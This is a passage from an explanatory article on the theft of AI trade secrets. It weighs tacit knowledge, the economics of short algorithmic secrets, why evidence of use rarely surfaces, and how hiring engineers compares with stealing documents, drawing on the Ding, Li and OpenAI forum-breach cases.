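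Nothing from OpenAI's forum is known to have surfaced, either for sale or in a competitor's model, though it would be hard to recognise if it had. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave an example of how fast methods spread in a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said OpenAI had been first to make reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and other companies, including his own, had made them too, all within about six months. He did not suggest that anyone had stolen the idea. If a competitor had learned something similar from a stolen forum post, outsiders would have seen much the same thing.

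### Why documents may not be enough

Engineers rely on a lot of tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and seldom write down. A chip specification records the design the team chose, but it usually leaves out the designs that failed, the faults that appeared only under heavy load, and which colleague knows how to fix them. Anyone who builds from the specification has to learn these things for themselves.

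The same files are therefore more useful to some people than to others. Li had helped train xAI's Grok model, so he would have understood much of the code he allegedly took. Ding was in a weaker position because he wrote software, and many of his files described hardware that other teams had designed. Meituan had already turned him down for his lack of chip experience, and the specifications could not give him that experience. The hacker who copied OpenAI's forum posts may have had no colleague to ask about them.

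Google's TPU chips also depend on its own machines, network cards and management software, so a competitor that copied only the chip would still have to build or replace the rest. The Next Web calls this combination the part of Google that is "genuinely difficult to replicate". That makes the documents valuable, but a competitor would need much more than the documents to reproduce the system. The files on Google's GPU systems were probably easier to reuse, because many competitors already used the same chips.

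The equipment would also have been expensive. If a suitable AI chip costs $30,000, MiraclePlus's $300,000 would buy ten, and the $8 million that Ding and his first Chinese business partner hoped to raise would buy about 270. A cluster of 10,000 chips, the smallest that fits Ding's boast about "tens of thousands", would cost $300 million. Zhisuan planned to sell management software and have its customers buy the chips, but it would still have needed a large cluster for testing, because some faults appear only when thousands of machines exchange results.

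Trade secrets also lose value over time. Amodei estimated in the same interview that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of model intelligence by a factor of about four each year, so it halves every six months. At that rate, a stolen method that halves the cost of training would put its new owner about six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and one that saves 10% would put it about four weeks ahead.

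But how fast a secret loses its value depends on who receives it. Amodei put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. He had reason to stress the gap because he was arguing for export controls. If he was roughly right, though, a design that Google regards as old could still be new to a Chinese chipmaker. This is one reason to doubt that Ding's files were worthless just because he didn't succeed with them.

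### Can a few lines of code be worth $100 million?

The objections about hardware and missing experience are weaker for algorithmic secrets, some of which are short enough to remember. Amodei's remark about "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" is the best-known version of this argument. He made it while describing Anthropic's proposals to the White House, one of which concerned industrial espionage. He did not name a secret, explain how he arrived at the figure or give an example of a theft.

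The figure could mean several things: what the company spent to discover the method, what the method saves, or what a buyer would pay for it. Only the second is easy to check from outside. If a method cuts the cost of training by 10%, its value depends on how much its owner spends:

| Spending on training | Saving from a method that cuts costs by 10% |
|---|---|
| $300,000 (MiraclePlus's investment in Zhisuan) | $30,000 |
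| $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion |

Amodei said in the interview that developers were approaching the last two levels of spending. At that scale, a small change to the code could plausibly be worth $100 million, even if it is not a historic discovery. About 13 improvements of 10% each would add up to the fourfold yearly gain he described.

This arithmetic supports his claim that such secrets can exist, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen one. The experts at RAND's workshop also thought that a major idea could leak in a phone call, which gives some independent support to the claim that these secrets are portable, but that was a judgement too. No known sale or court award has valued a few lines of an AI company's code at $100 million.

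The table also shows why a small thief gains little. A method that saves a leading developer $100 million would save Zhisuan only enough to buy one chip. To get the full value, a thief has to pass the secret to a company that already spends heavily on training. The value to such a company may even grow for a while. Amodei said spending on models was rising about tenfold a year. At that rate, a method that still saved 10% a year later would save ten times as much money.

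Export controls may leave Chinese developers with fewer chips on which to use a stolen method, which would reduce the dollars it saves. But a company that cannot buy more chips at any price may have a greater need than a richer competitor for methods that get more out of each one. Companies can also develop such methods themselves, as Amodei's own example shows. He said the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American developers, and he treated its low costs as in line with the industry's normal trend.

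Short secrets are not always easy to use, either. Someone who holds a company's entire code base must work out which few lines among perhaps millions matter, and then check that they still help in a different system. An engineer who worked on the code may know at once, but anyone else may have to pay for many test runs to find out.

### Why proof of use is rare

If a company uses a stolen method, the evidence is in its code, messages and training records. The owner of the secret can see these only with a court's help, and few lawsuits last long enough for that to happen.

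Criminal trials don't settle whether stolen material helped anyone, because prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone used it. The jurors in Ding's case did not have to decide whether Zhisuan had built anything from the documents. Use matters more at sentencing, when a judge weighs the harm, so Ding's lawyers reminded Chhabria of his finding.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. Google and the FBI stopped Ding before he could move to China, and a restraining order kept Li out of AI work at OpenAI. A thief who reaches a new employer unnoticed is more likely to use the material and less likely to appear in court records. So even if none of the known thefts helped anyone, thefts that never became public may have.

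A lack of evidence that stolen material was used counts for more when use would probably have been discovered. Discovery was more likely in a case like Ding's than in the forum breach, where nobody knows who the hacker was. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was initially a 50% chance that a recipient used the material. If use had an 80% chance of being discovered in a case like Ding's, finding no evidence lowers the probability of use to about 17%. If that chance was only 10% for the forum breach, the probability falls only to about 47%.

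The evidence is incomplete even in Ding's case, because American agents could search his home and his Google accounts but had no power to search Zhisuan's office in China. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone there, but that does not prove that he had not.

### Hiring engineers instead

A company that wants a competitor's know-how can often hire the people who have it. This is legal as long as they don't bring trade secrets with them, and it provides tacit knowledge that documents lack. A new employee can explain why an experiment failed, notice when a training run is going wrong and keep finding better methods as old ones become outdated.

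Hiring can also be cheap. Rongshu, the first Chinese company to hire Ding, offered him about $14,800 a month, or less than $180,000 a year, plus a bonus and stock. Experienced researchers at the leading developers cost far more, as the $7 million Li received for some of his xAI shares suggests, but even $7 million is a small part of the $100 million Amodei mentioned.

Far more people have changed employers than have been accused of theft. xAI said that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI or accepted jobs there in 2025, and it accused only four of them of taking or keeping material. OpenAI said in November 2026 that 400 Apple employees had left to join it, while Apple's suit named two former employees as defendants. These figures come from companies in litigation and do not show how much each person knew, and many of the Apple staff probably design devices rather than AI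 models. Still, two or three sets of copied files probably did not move more know-how between companies than hundreds of experienced people did.

Theft has an advantage over hiring where exact details matter. Nobody can memorise an entire code base, a chip's specifications or a model's weights, and a company that hires an engineer gets none of these lawfully. Theft may also appeal more to companies that struggle to recruit, such as Chinese developers that want engineers who prefer to stay in California. It has almost no advantage for a training method that fits in a few sentences, because an engineer who joins a competitor already knows the method. The law forbids the engineer to reveal it, but their former employer will seldom find out if they do.
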